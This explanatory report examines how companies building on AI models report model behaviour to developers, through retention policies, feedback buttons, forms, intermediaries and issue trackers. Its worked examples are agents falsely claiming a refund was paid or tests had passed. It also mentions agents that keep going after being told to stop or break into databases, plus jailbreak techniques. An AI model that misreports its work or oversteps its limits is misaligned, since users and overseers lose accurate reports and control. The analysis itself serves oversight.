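# How companies that build on AI models report model behaviour to the developers, and what those reports miss

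## What deployers see and developers do not

The developer of an AI model is the company that trains it and offers access to it. EU law calls this company the provider. Most organisations that use a model in their work are deployers, which put another company's model into their own product or process. They usually do this through an API, the interface their software uses to send requests to the model and receive its answers. The deployer builds a harness around the model, the instructions, tools, memory and settings that turn a general model into, say, a booking assistant. The end user is the person who uses the finished product, often without knowing which model is behind it.

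Deployers watch the model do real work that the developer often sees little of, so the developer depends partly on their reports. These reports also interest alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend and to detect when the systems do not. Much of the published evidence on such reporting comes from coding tools and consumer chat products. Developers run many of these products themselves and see far more of their traffic than of an API customer's, which limits how far the findings apply to API customers.

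### A refund that never arrived

Suppose a company runs customer service for an online shop and can pay refunds on the shop's behalf. A customer asks the company's chat agent to refund a broken kettle. The agent tells her that the refund has gone through when it has not.

Answering a customer's refund request takes several API requests. The company's software sends the model a system prompt (the company's standing instructions), the customer's message and a list of tools the model may call. The model replies with a call to the refund tool. The software runs the tool on the company's systems and sends the result back as text in a new request, along with the conversation so far. The model then writes the sentence the customer reads. The prompts, answers and tool calls make up the transcript.

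| | Customer | Deployer | Cloud platform, if any | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | No | Wrote it | Passes through its servers | Arrives with each direct request |
| Transcript | Her own chat | All of it | While it keeps logs | While it keeps logs |
| Tool results | No | Yes, and can check them against payment records | As text in the requests | As text in the requests |
| Whether the money arrived | Yes, in time | Yes, if it checks | No | Rarely |
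| Model version | Usually not | The name it asked for | The name it serves | The exact version and recent changes to it |
| Other companies' traffic | No | No | Its own customers', within their contracts | Its own customers', within their contracts |

A deployer can check its payment records to establish that a refund was never made, then read its log of the conversation. Suppose the log shows that the refund tool returned "queued for approval" and the model then said the refund was complete. The deployer now knows what went wrong but not why. Its system prompt may have pushed the model towards reassurance, or the word "queued" may be unclear. The model may make this mistake once in a thousand conversations whatever the wording, or it may have started making it after a recent update. The deployer can rerun the conversation with a different prompt and count how often the error recurs, but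 it cannot check whether other companies' agents make the same error.

A developer with access to the traffic could check whether those other agents also report queued actions as finished, and whether the behaviour is tied to one version of the model. But the developer does not have the payment record. If the tool had wrongly returned "success", the model would have passed on what it received, the transcript would contain no visible error, and the developer could not tell from the traffic that the money was missing. Outcomes do sometimes appear in the traffic, for instance when the customer returns to the same chat to complain, but the developer cannot count on this.

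Intermediaries divide the knowledge further. If a reseller packages the model as a help-desk product for a shop, the reseller holds the system prompt and the shop holds the payment records. Cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock sell access to other companies' models, and the choice of platform determines who handles the data. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, as of late November 2026, Anthropic is the data processor for customers who use its own API or access its Claude models through Microsoft Foundry. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed version of the service, the cloud company is the data processor.

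### What the developers keep by default

Contracts decide how much of this traffic the developer can use, and the usual terms for paying API customers are restrictive.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not train on data from companies that pay to build on their models unless the company agrees. OpenAI has applied this rule since 1 March 2023, according to its API documentation as of November 2026, and Anthropic requires the customer's express permission. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 23 March, Google does not use paying customers' prompts or responses to improve its products. It does use free-tier prompts and responses, and human reviewers may read them once Google has disconnected them from the customer's account. Deployers who serve users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom must use the paid service.

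Developers keep API customers' prompts and responses for only a short time by default. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days unless the law or a need to protect its services or others calls for longer. As of June 2026, Anthropic committed to deleting API inputs and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions (*How long do you store my organization’s data?*). By November, its API documentation gave a stricter default, under which Anthropic does not retain conversation content except for its most capable models and for features that need storage. Google logs prompts and responses from the paid Gemini API "for a limited period of time" but does not give a number of days. Customers can lengthen these periods by using certain features. OpenAI's Conversations interface, for example, stores a conversation until the customer deletes it.

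In the refund case, the purpose of the logs matters more than how long they are kept. Google uses logs from its paid services only to detect and prevent violations of its prohibited-use policy and to make disclosures required by law. OpenAI says its logs help it enforce its usage policies and reduce harmful uses. These systems are not meant to catch a polite but false statement about a kettle, so the transcript would most likely expire unread. If one of Anthropic's classifiers (automated systems that sort text by content) had flagged the chat as a policy violation, Anthropic could have kept the text for two years and the classifier's score for seven. If the customer notices the missing money only on a card statement five weeks later, an ordinary 30-day log will have been deleted before anyone knows it contained a mistake.

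Some deployers negotiate zero-retention contracts, under which the developer stores no prompts or responses after returning the answer. OpenAI and Anthropic grant these contracts case by case. On Google's cloud, according to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* as of October 2026, a customer gets zero retention by taking several steps, such as declining optional logging, setting one interface not to store conversations, and avoiding Google Search as a source for answers, because that feature always stores queries. Even under a zero-retention contract, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and can keep flagged content for up to two years.

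OpenAI lists financial records, health data and confidential business plans among the material its customers handle. An agent's false statement can do serious damage in such work, and where those customers have zero data retention, the developer has almost no records to review.

By contrast, Anthropic has required 30 days' data retention for its strongest models, which it calls covered models, since 9 June 2026. Its *Covered Models* list has grown twice since then, most recently on 9 November with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives as the reason that some attacks show up only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. Automated systems scan the retained data. By default no Anthropic employee can read it, but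 a small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled route, for example after a flag. Anthropic would therefore keep the refund transcript for 30 days, but the rule gives no one there a reason to open it.

Zero-retention customers objected to rules of this kind, and both companies have since built monitoring that runs on logs the customer controls. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) previews a system that looks for patterns across related interactions. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity. In late November, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that Anthropic had opened a similar service as a public beta. Its alerts contain no prompts or responses, and no employee of Anthropic or the cloud provider can review the conversations.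 For a limited time, some eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention.

These systems can catch misbehaviour by AI agents as well as misuse by people. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that carries on after being told to stop, and Pogorelec mentions agents that exploit software flaws to get into databases without authorisation. A false refund message is a much milder failure, and neither company names anything like it as a target. If such a system did raise an alert, the developer would learn only the type of event, and would need the deployer to volunteer the transcript to find out what had happened.

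On a cloud platform, even the companies' own documents can leave it unclear whether a developer has ever held a transcript like the customer-service company's. Google leaves prompt logging off by default for other companies' models. For models it designates "Advanced AI", including Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra, it logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days unless the developer has approved an exemption. Google says customers of Claude Fable 5 must enable the sharing of this data with Anthropic, while Anthropic states that the retained data stays in Google's cloud.

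### How word reaches the developer

Information about the refund could travel to the developer in four ways, which differ in who decides that it should move.

An engineer at the customer-service company might write to the developer's support desk. This is a spontaneous report, meaning that someone chose to send it, and the developer cannot tell from it how many similar cases went unreported. Deployers can also volunteer records in bulk. Under Google's *Data Logging and Sharing* terms, a paying customer can switch on logging, select conversations, rate them and share them with Google, which may use them to train and evaluate models. The developer gets real transcripts this way, but only those the customer selected and had permission to share.

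Solicited reports begin with a question from the developer. For example, the developer might ask fifty customers trying a new model whether their agents ever claim to have finished an action that failed. Because the developer knows which customers it asked, it can also count those who saw no problem and those who did not answer.

The law requires some reports. OpenAI, for instance, must report apparent child sexual abuse material, and it keeps images that its systems flag as such even for zero-retention customers. Those customers remain responsible for any reporting duties of their own. An error such as a missing refund is unlikely to trigger a legal duty to report.

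Developers can also analyse traffic without waiting for a complaint. If the contract permits, Anthropic may anonymise a customer's data for research or statistics and keep it for longer. Analysing traffic could reveal mistakes that no customer noticed, such as the model saying a refund had been paid when it was only queued. But the developer needs access to the text, and someone has to think to look for that mistake. The technical data that developers collect anyway is no substitute for the text. For paid use, Google records token counts (a measure of the length of prompts and responses), software errors and safety-filter triggers, but a fluent false answer may not affect any of these.

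### From the mistake to a fix

A deployer's report leads to a change only after several steps, each of which can fail. The behaviour has to occur, someone has to notice it and attribute it to the model, someone has to send the report, and the developer has to diagnose the problem and act on it.

When an agent wrongly tells a customer that her refund is on its way, the mistake is hard to notice because it pleases her. She may even give the chat five stars. If she later checks her statement, she may call, but the clerk sees only a missing payment, assumes a slow bank or a failed payment system, pays the refund by hand and closes the ticket. Nobody connects the problem with the model unless somebody compares the transcript with the tool's result, and even then the fault may lie in the harness.

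An engineer who does make the comparison can fix the problem most quickly by adding a rule to the company's own software that blocks any announcement of a refund until the payment system has confirmed it. This solves the company's problem, while a report to the developer would take time and might require permission to share a customer's data. The contract also gives the company little reason to report. Google, for example, makes deployers solely responsible for the actions of agentic services they build on its API. The developer therefore hears nothing, just as it would if the agent had never made the mistake.

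If the engineer writes anyway, the developer must work out from her message whether the model, the prompt or the tool was at fault. The developer may no longer have its own copy of the exchange, and her message may leave out the system prompt, which contains the line "always reassure the customer". Even if the developer finds the cause, it may judge the error too rare to justify retraining, or may correct it in a later model that this deployer does not adopt for another year.

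## Feedback buttons, forms and support contacts

An engineer can report the false refund message to the developer through a rating button, a web form, an email address or a support ticket. If her company is a large customer, she may also have an account manager to call. Other customers cannot see what she sends. Most of the buttons are in products that the developer runs itself, such as a chat app or a page for trying out prompts, so she may not have one for the refund conversation, which took place in a shop's chat window.

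### Rating buttons

A customer may see a thumbs-down button under an AI agent's message. If she clicks it, her feedback goes to the company that built the chat window, and the model's developer learns of it only if that company passes it on.

OpenAI's button for API customers is in the Playground, a web page where they test prompts. According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, the button stays hidden until an owner of the customer's account enables it, and accounts with zero data retention cannot enable it. A user who clicks it can send the conversation so far, including uploaded files. OpenAI may use this to measure model quality and to inform later evaluation and training. The refund conversation happened in the live service, so to report it this way, the engineer would have to rebuild it in the Playground with the system prompt,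 the customer's message and a stand-in for the refund tool. The model might well give a correct answer the second time.

Google has a button that avoids this problem. In AI Studio, its site for building with Gemini models, customers can rate test conversations, vote between two answers shown side by side, and rate single entries in the log of their own API requests. Google's *Feedback* says that such a rating sends the full request, the model's response, the parameters and the metadata, plus any comment. The engineer could therefore rate the request in which the agent announced the refund, if her company had already turned on logging. Google deletes these logs after 55 days by default, so the entry would still exist if the customer noticed the missing money on a card statement five weeks later. Logs saved in a dataset don't expire, but a project can store only 1,000 logs by default, and a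 busy help desk could reach that limit in a day. The engineer could also send Google a whole dataset of failed refunds.

Anthropic's Claude apps, including the business versions, have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. When a business user clicks one, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may use it for research and training, according to *Is my data used for model training?*. The company removes user and customer IDs before using the feedback. This protects the sender, but it probably also prevents researchers from asking the sender follow-up questions, such as whether a payment arrived. The stored conversation also leaves out raw content from connectors (links to outside services such as Google Drive) unless someone has copied it into the chat. If Claude misread a payment record it had fetched through a connector, Anthropic would receive its false statement but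 not the record needed to check it.

If a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training rates an answer, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation, according to the company's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Developers can also train models on the ratings themselves, although the people who give them are not a representative sample of users.

### Reporting commands in coding tools

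Programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can type /feedback during a session. The command sends Anthropic the full conversation, including code, and Anthropic keeps it for five years, according to its *Data usage*. The user can also open an issue in a public repository at the same time. The command is off by default for customers who use Claude through a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry, so a company may lose this channel by buying through its usual cloud supplier.

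Claude Code also sometimes asks how the session is going. The answer records only a rating. A second question may then ask whether Anthropic can look at the transcript. If the user agrees, the tool uploads the conversation and the raw session log, after removing any access keys it recognises but leaving the source code unchanged. Anthropic keeps this upload for up to six months and cannot train on it. A company that wants to report a fault without contributing training data would therefore do better with the survey than with /feedback, but it has to wait for the survey to appear. Organisations with zero data retention never see the request for a transcript.

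OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a /feedback command too. It sends the Codex maintainers the logs and diagnostics that the user chooses to include, according to OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI*. Neither company promises a personal reply in its instructions.

These commands work well partly because the developer built both the model and the harness, so it knows what instructions and tools the coding agent had even if the user does not mention them. A refund agent runs in a harness that the developer has never seen. The agent's builder could add a similar command, but the reports would go to the builder.

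### Forms, inboxes and support tickets

A web form can take a report wherever the failure happened. OpenAI has one for examples of its models not meeting the sender's expectations, and it tells senders that their submissions help its research team. Anyone who fills it in also agrees that OpenAI may use the data to improve the model through training and evaluations, which are repeatable tests of how often a model shows a behaviour. The form's notice does not offer a reply or a way to agree to only one of these uses.

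Anthropic takes reports by email at a user-safety inbox, which it monitors for "erroneous, biased, or even offensive responses". That would cover a false refund message, though an engineer might not think of a wrong statement about a kettle as a user-safety issue. On a separate help page, *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*, the company asks people who report safety issues for enough detail to replicate them. It also wants to hear about safety measures that get in the way of ordinary use. It has separate forms for content that breaks its policies and for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that reliably defeat a model's safeguards across many harmful requests. An email includes only what the sender puts in it, so the engineer would have to attach the transcript and name the model version herself.

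Google Cloud customers can use the form for reporting suspected abuse to report generated output that contains inaccurate information as well. As with Anthropic's inbox, the form's label may discourage people from sending reports that Google would accept.

Google's reward programme for flaws in its AI products offers up to $20,000, but it excludes jailbreaks, alignment issues and prompt injections, in which hidden text in a document or web page hijacks a model, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google wants researchers to report problems with a model's content through the feedback buttons in its products. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that the buttons capture details its safety teams need for diagnosis, such as the user's context and the model version. That is a good reason for someone using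 Google's own chat app to use the buttons, but a deployer gets a comparable record only by rating an entry in its API log.

The most useful thing to include in a support ticket is the request ID, a unique code returned with each API response. OpenAI recommends that customers log these codes in their live services so that its support team can troubleshoot more efficiently. If OpenAI still has the request, support staff could presumably find it without asking the customer to send it again. A ticket is more likely than a form to get an answer, because support staff's job is to answer customers. But their first aim is to get the customer's product working, and if they close a ticket by advising the customer to reword the prompt, the problem may never reach anyone who trains the model.

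Developers publish very little about what account managers do with complaints about model behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation mentions account teams only as the people who switch on zero data retention for each new organisation. Unlike a form, an account manager could ask for a missing system prompt or arrange for one researcher to read a transcript under a confidentiality agreement. Outsiders cannot tell whether such conversations lead to many of the fixes, and a small deployer without an account manager has no equivalent.

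### Permission to share the transcript

When the kettle customer typed her name and order number into the chat, the shop received them for selling and refunding kettles. The shop's contract with the customer-service company probably limits what the company may do with the shop's data. Sending each message to the model's developer fits within that contract, because the agent cannot answer otherwise. But OpenAI may use feedback form submissions to train and test its models, and the customer-service company cannot grant that right because the shop never gave it.

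The developers make the sender responsible for this problem. Anyone who shares API data with OpenAI or logs with Google must confirm that they have the necessary permissions, and both companies tell customers not to include sensitive, confidential or proprietary information. The legal roles can also change. In data protection law, a controller decides how and why to use personal data, while a processor handles it on the controller's behalf. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* says that the commercial customer is the controller when Anthropic works as its processor, but that Anthropic may train on material the customer explicitly reports. As of April 2025, Google placed feedback and direct communications from paying API customers under terms that treat both parties as controllers. A shop that agreed to let a processor handle its chats may not have agreed to share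 them with another controller.

Removing the customer's name solves only part of this. The system prompt may contain refund limits or fraud detection rules that the shop would regard as proprietary. It may also contain the line "always reassure the customer", which the developer would need to see. An engineer who follows the sharing terms strictly could delete the cause of the error from her report.

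Training is also hard to undo. Anthropic lets individuals request deletion of their personal data but warns that this is complex when the data is in a training set. If the shop ends its contract and asks for all its data back, the customer-service company may be unable to retrieve a transcript it donated.

The engineer can avoid much of this by reproducing the error with invented data. She makes up a customer and an order, writes a dummy refund tool that always returns "queued for approval", and runs the conversation until the model makes the false claim. This is quick if the error is frequent. If the model makes the mistake once in a thousand conversations, she needs about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it, and her invented customer may lack whatever triggered the original error. She still needs the shop's consent to include its real system prompt.

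If the reproduction works, she can turn it into an evaluation and share it with OpenAI, which encourages this by running up to seven shared evaluations a week for free. OpenAI also gives some customers free daily usage if they share their ordinary traffic, but this doesn't cover tool use, which a refund agent needs. Customers with zero data retention can't use either offer.

### Reports that stop at an intermediary

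Many deployers reach a model through another company, and that company often has a feedback channel of its own.

OpenRouter gives its customers access to many developers' models through one API. A customer can flag a single generation (one answer from a model) and choose a category such as latency, billing, formatting or "Incorrect Response", which would cover the false refund message. The customer adds a comment, and OpenRouter attaches the generation's ID. OpenRouter's *Report Feedback* says the company's own team reviews the reports to improve routing, error handling, billing and reliability. It does not say whether OpenRouter passes any reports to the model's developer.

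OpenRouter's data rules make it unlikely that the company routinely forwards transcripts. It does not store prompts or responses by default, apart from a few exceptions for safety and legal duties, and says it shares prompts only to deliver its service or meet legal duties. A customer can switch on private logging, but OpenRouter does not look at those logs. It can use the text to improve its product only if the customer separately agrees, in return for a 1 percent discount. Its reviewers may therefore have little more than a category, a comment and some technical data. They can still help the customer, for example by sending its requests to a different provider. If a model's behaviour was at fault, this would move the customer's traffic away from the problem without alerting the developer.

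Salesforce's Models API lets companies call models from OpenAI and other developers inside Salesforce's business software. Each answer comes with an ID, and the company's application can send back a record with that ID, a rating of "GOOD" or "BAD" and a written comment. Salesforce stores the record in Data 360, the platform where the company keeps its own data, and cuts the comment to 1,024 characters, which leaves room for a paragraph describing a problem but not for the system prompt and transcript. The API does not interpret the comment. Salesforce intends the record to help the company itself find and filter its feedback, and its instructions do not describe any way to send the record to the model's developer.

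Other Salesforce products also keep feedback and data away from the developer. For one of its coding tools, Salesforce's *Troubleshooting* says that the company shares ratings and comments with no one else. Salesforce's *Trust Layer* describes agreements under which outside developers such as OpenAI retain none of the data they receive. Salesforce also tells customers of Tableau, its data-analysis product, that no human looks at the data sent to the model. Companies buy these products partly because of such promises. But under the retention agreements, if a Salesforce customer complained to OpenAI about a false answer, OpenAI would have no copy of it to check.

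Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, comes closest to the refund case. A company that runs a Zendesk AI agent can open its conversation logs, check whether the agent understood the customer and answered correctly, and send Zendesk feedback. Zendesk's *Sharing feedback about generative replies for AI agents* says that Zendesk's AI researchers use this feedback to improve the replies. The researchers can change Zendesk's prompts and tools, which may well be the right fix. If the fault is in the underlying model, someone at Zendesk has to recognise that and report it to the developer.

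An intermediary could be a better reporter than any single shop because it sees complaints from many customers about the same model. It could notice, for example, that agents at forty shops had begun in the same week to describe queued refunds as finished. Neither OpenRouter nor Salesforce documents a process for telling developers about such patterns, though they may do so privately through their own account managers.

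### What a useful report contains

If the customer-service company sends only a thumbs-down on the refund message, the developer learns that someone disliked a polite answer but can't tell whether the problem was its tone, its speed or its accuracy. Attaching the transcript helps if it includes the tool's result, "queued for approval", which contradicts the claim that the refund had gone through.

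In March 2026 Anthropic began investigating complaints that Claude Code had become worse. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published the following month, the company says that it found the reports hard at first to tell apart from normal variation in user feedback. It eventually traced them to three changes in its own products and credited the people who had used /feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples online. Anthropic controlled the harness in that case and could inspect every change to it. For an agent in someone else's harness, the sender has to supply that information, and a report on the refund error could look like this:

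| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model and route | Exact model name in the request; called directly or through a named cloud platform |
| Request | Request ID, date and time |
| Settings | Reasoning level, other parameters and tool definitions; last change to our prompt or tools on 3 October |
| Transcript | System prompt, customer's message, tool call, tool result ("queued for approval") and the model's reply ("Your refund has gone through") |
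| Expected behaviour | Tell the customer that the refund is waiting for approval |
| Outcome | No refund in the payment records nine days later; customer telephoned |
| Frequency | 12 false confirmations in 3,000 chats with a queued refund, 1–14 November; 1 in 2,800 during the two weeks before |
| Permission | Customer details invented; shop has agreed to share the prompt; name of a person who can answer questions |

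The frequency entry takes the most work because someone has to search the logs for every queued refund, not just the ones that led to complaints. It gives the developer a denominator, the number of conversations in which the error could have happened. In this example, the error rate rose about elevenfold within a month. The company had not changed its prompt or tools since 3 October, so it is reasonable to suspect a model update. Without that date, the developer could just as reasonably suspect the company's prompt or tools.

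The expected behaviour is worth writing down even if it seems obvious, because another shop might approve every queued refund automatically and accept its agent calling them complete. A developer who sees only the transcript can't tell which kind of shop this is. If the engineer has time for only part of the form, she should start with the request ID, the outcome and the frequency. The developer may still be able to find the transcript from the ID, but it depends on her for the outcome and the frequency.

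## Public issue trackers and developer forums

If the engineer posts in a public issue tracker or a developer forum instead, other customers can read her report, add to it and dispute it. An issue tracker lists problems and requests that people have filed about a piece of software. Each entry, called an issue, has its own page for discussion. A forum is less structured, and anyone can answer the questions people post.

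Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have a tracker on the code-hosting site GitHub for their coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The refund agent has no such tracker because its harness belongs to the customer-service company. To report its false message publicly, the engineer would probably use a forum such as the one OpenAI runs for people who build on its API. But most of the recent evidence comes from the coding agents' trackers, so suppose also that a programmer at the same company uses Claude Code, and it reports that all his tests have passed when it never ran them.

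### How an issue moves through a tracker

The programmer opens a new issue and fills in a template that asks for details such as the software version and the steps that led to the problem. While he types, GitHub can show him up to three existing issues that look similar, a feature announced in GitHub's *Detecting Duplicate Issues* (2026). He can open one of them or carry on with his own.

Most of what happens after a user files an issue in Claude Code's tracker is automatic. *Claude Code Issue Tracker* (azkore, 2026) describes the process as of March. azkore discloses that Claude researched and wrote the analysis, so its counts deserve some caution, but the files that define the automation are public.

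One Claude model reads each new issue and attaches labels such as "bug" or "needs-repro", which means staff need a way to reproduce the problem. Its instructions forbid it to comment. Other labels name a part of the product, such as "area:model", which appears on Good First Issue, a site that lists open issues for volunteers. If the issue about the false test result got that label, anyone at Anthropic searching for complaints about the model itself could find it.

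Another Claude model looks for duplicates and posts links to them in a comment. If the programmer does nothing, a script closes his issue three days later. He can prevent this by giving the comment a thumbs-down, if he knows to do so. Issues that aren't closed as duplicates go stale after 14 days without activity, and a script closes them 14 days after that unless at least ten people have given them a thumbs-up. Closed issues lock after a week, and then nobody can add to them.

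By 14 March, people had filed 32,769 issues, and about 2,000 more were arriving each week. Of the 26,792 closed issues, 10,069 had the duplicate label. azkore estimates that bots accounted for between 49 and 71 percent of all closures.

No team could carefully read 2,000 issues a week, and closing true duplicates saves everyone time. But this works better for crashes than for model behaviour. People who see the same error code have probably hit the same bug, but when two people report that an agent gave false test results, the causes may differ, because one model may have invented the result while the other never received an error message that the harness should have passed on. Closing duplicates also hides how common a problem is. If forty people report false test results, thirty-nine of their issues may be closed with a link to the fortieth, and Anthropic learns the number only if someone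 counts the links.

azkore also describes a loop. A bot closes an issue as a duplicate of another unfixed one, the lock stops further comments, the user files again, and the bot matches the new issue to the locked one. Each round spreads the evidence and the thumbs-up over more pages, so it becomes harder for any one issue to collect the ten it needs.

Other projects close issues more carefully. The team behind Next.js, a framework for building websites, had found that closing issues for inactivity also removed reports worth keeping. According to *How we closed 1500 GitHub issues*, the team used AI to research old issues before closing them and gave people 14 days to ask for an issue to be reopened. By 4 September 2026, only 3 of 1,462 issues had reopened. The team takes this as a sign that it got most of the decisions right. It may be right, but someone who reported a bug two years ago may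 no longer read the notifications.

### Replies from staff

Few reports get a visible reply from the company. Haque (2026), in *Characterizing Visual Accessibility Issues in AI Developer Tools*, collected reports of problems such as screen readers that cannot follow an agent's output. Project maintainers had taken part in 4.2 percent of the 263 reports about Claude Code and 2.8 percent of the 71 about Codex. Bots had closed 73.8 percent of the Claude Code reports. Accessibility complaints may get less attention than others, so maintainers' participation could be higher in reports about model behaviour. Staff may also act on a report without replying, but the sender can't tell whether they have, and so has little reason to write the next report as carefully.

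Closure rates are a poor measure of whether anyone fixed the problem. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) reports a closure rate of 81.8 percent for Gemini CLI, with a median resolution time of nearly 11 days. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, had a closure rate of only 54.0 percent but a median resolution time of less than a day. The study suggests that OpenCode's maintainers deal quickly with the most solvable issues and put off the rest. They would usually put off complaints about model behaviour, since they can't retrain the models OpenCode runs on.

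### What publicity adds and what it costs

When a programmer reports on a public issue tracker that a model gave a false test result, a stranger can reply that the same thing happened on a different computer with a different project. That reply makes it less likely that the programmer's own settings caused the problem. A private report gets no such confirmation unless the model's developer looks for it.

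Members of the public sometimes diagnose faults as well as report them. In early 2026, Claude Code users complained that names they had given to saved sessions kept disappearing. One of them traced the fault through the compiled program, which searched for the name only in the last 64 kilobytes of the session file. As the conversation grew, the name fell outside that range. Others tested successive versions and posted workarounds. azkore found at least 12 issues about this family of bugs, none with a comment from known Anthropic staff, although one engineer promised on a related issue to raise the reports with the team. The users could diagnose the bug because the harness ran on their own machines. They can't inspect the model in the same way, so for a false test result they can mostly just add more examples.

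Publicity also puts pressure on the developer. A developer can leave a support ticket unanswered without anyone but the sender noticing, but customers and journalists can see a public issue with hundreds of thumbs-up. Specific public examples helped Anthropic trace the decline in Claude Code in spring 2026.

But the sender of a public report has to leave things out. The refund engineer can't post the shop's system prompt or the customer's order on a forum, and her employer may not want competitors to read that its agent misinforms people. Some trackers partly solve this by allowing confidential reports. Bennée (2026), in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, explains that QEMU, which makes software for emulating computers, asks people to mark security reports as confidential so that only project members can see them. A report about a model could also be confidential, but then no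 other deployer could confirm it.

Public reports also influence one another. If a widely read post claims that a model has become lazy since Tuesday's update, people who would have shrugged off a bad session now see it as evidence and describe it in the same words. Twenty such reports may add little evidence to the first. The developer can partly check for this by asking for transcripts from before the post appeared, or by looking at when the bad sessions happened rather than when people reported them.

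### What counts as a bug

The largest study of these trackers is about software faults, but its treatment of model behaviour shows how easily such behaviour goes unrecorded. In *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026) collected bug-labelled issues closed by 12 December 2025 from the Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI trackers. They read these by hand and removed duplicates, test entries, reports about obsolete features, and reports they attributed to misuse or a user's configuration errors.

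| Tool | Total issues | Closed issues with a bug label | Bugs studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 14,804 | 3,536 | 2,343 |
| Codex | 3,883 | 1,897 | 1,192 |
| Gemini CLI | 7,988 | 618 | 329 |
| All three | 26,675 | 6,051 | 3,864 |

The study built its categories from a sample of 200 issues per tool, then sorted all 3,864 bugs by type, cause, symptom and location in the software. Functional bugs, in which a core feature does not work as intended, made up 67.0 percent. Usability and interface bugs made up 17.9 percent, compatibility bugs 7.6 percent, performance bugs 5.9 percent and security bugs 1.7 percent. The security figure is probably too low, because people often report security flaws privately.

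"Functional" is too broad a category to reveal much about model behaviour. It includes any case in which a tool displays a code change instead of applying it, whatever the reason. Zhang and colleagues' classification by cause is more informative. It attributes 385 bugs, or 10.0 percent, to the AI's logic and behaviour. In 145 of these the model had not followed explicit instructions, and in 122 its output was wrong or misleading. They also sorted the bugs by symptom and found 45 cases in which the tool claimed to have done something it had not. The programmer's false test result would belong in that group, and the false refund message is the same kind of failure in a different product.

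The study's definition of a functional bug excludes much of this behaviour. Zhang and colleagues write that a model's inherent inaccuracies, such as wrong output or misunderstood instructions, "could not essentially be a bug", because they only show that the model's predictions are unstable. They add that users rarely report such errors. They make an exception for tools that consistently go wrong on prompts with the same meaning.

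This rule is reasonable for a study of engineering faults, because a programmer can correct a wrong file path, but there may be no line of code to correct when a model occasionally misreads a request. For alignment research, though, the rule excludes much of what matters. The refund agent in the previous section's example report made its false claim in 12 of 3,000 chats. The rule would treat such inconsistent behaviour as instability, although it misled twelve customers.

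If maintainers think the same way, reports of the behaviour drop out of the research in stages. A maintainer reads about a single false test result, can't reproduce it, and doesn't label it a bug, so researchers who collect only issues with that label miss it. If the issue is labelled but stays open because nobody has a fix, researchers who study only closed issues miss it too. Researchers then remove duplicates, so a behaviour that two hundred people reported counts once. Readers of the final percentages may conclude that model behaviour is a minor source of trouble, and a maintainer who believes that has even less reason to label the next report as a bug.

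Zhang and colleagues give no count to support their remark that users rarely report a model's inaccuracies. Their data could not easily provide one, because the sample included only issues labelled as bugs. They suspect that reporting bias helps to explain the 10.0 percent, because they think people report failures that stop their work but tolerate or correct other poor output. The figure therefore reflects how often someone reported misbehaviour and someone else then labelled it a bug, rather than how often the models misbehaved.

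People also blame the model for things it didn't do. According to the study, many failures came from hidden errors or missing feedback after an earlier command. Zhang and colleagues inferred causes from the reports and discussions without reproducing the bugs, so some of their 385 cases may have had this kind of cause.

### OpenAI's forum in 2024

Three research teams studied OpenAI's developer forum in 2024. Their percentages date from the time of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they are weak evidence about current models. But unlike the tracker studies, the forum studies cover people who were building their own products on an API.

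A small group wrote a large share of the posts. *Voices from the Frontier* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2024) counted 169,928 posts up to July 2024. The 75 users at the forum's highest trust level, which it grants for participation, wrote 25,403 of them, or about 15 percent. The 26,998 users at the lowest level wrote 37,156, fewer than two each on average.

Hou and colleagues also sorted a sample of topics by subject. Of the 291 topics about the API and ChatGPT, 49.5 percent concerned the workings of the API, such as error messages and usage limits. Another 26.5 percent concerned specific features, 18.5 percent the performance of the models, and 5.5 percent (about 16 topics) security, privacy and bias. The sample included only open topics active in 2024 that had no accepted answer, so it leaves out problems the forum had already solved.

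In *An Empirical Study on Challenges for LLM Application Developers*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that 54 percent of 29,057 forum questions had fewer than three replies and only 8.98 percent had an accepted answer. The average wait for a reply was between 147 and 278 hours, depending on the part of the forum. They take this as evidence that the questions were hard, but concede that an easy question may need only one reply. A few replies that arrive months late can also greatly raise the average.

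Alam, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Developer Challenges on Large Language Models*, similarly found that over 51 percent of 26,474 questions had fewer than three replies. Troubleshooting was the most common type of question. They state that the forum does not mark accepted answers, but it evidently did, because Hou and colleagues filtered topics by that mark and Chen and colleagues reproduce a post that carries it. Many people who got the help they needed may not have used the mark, in which case the share who got help is higher than 8.98 percent.

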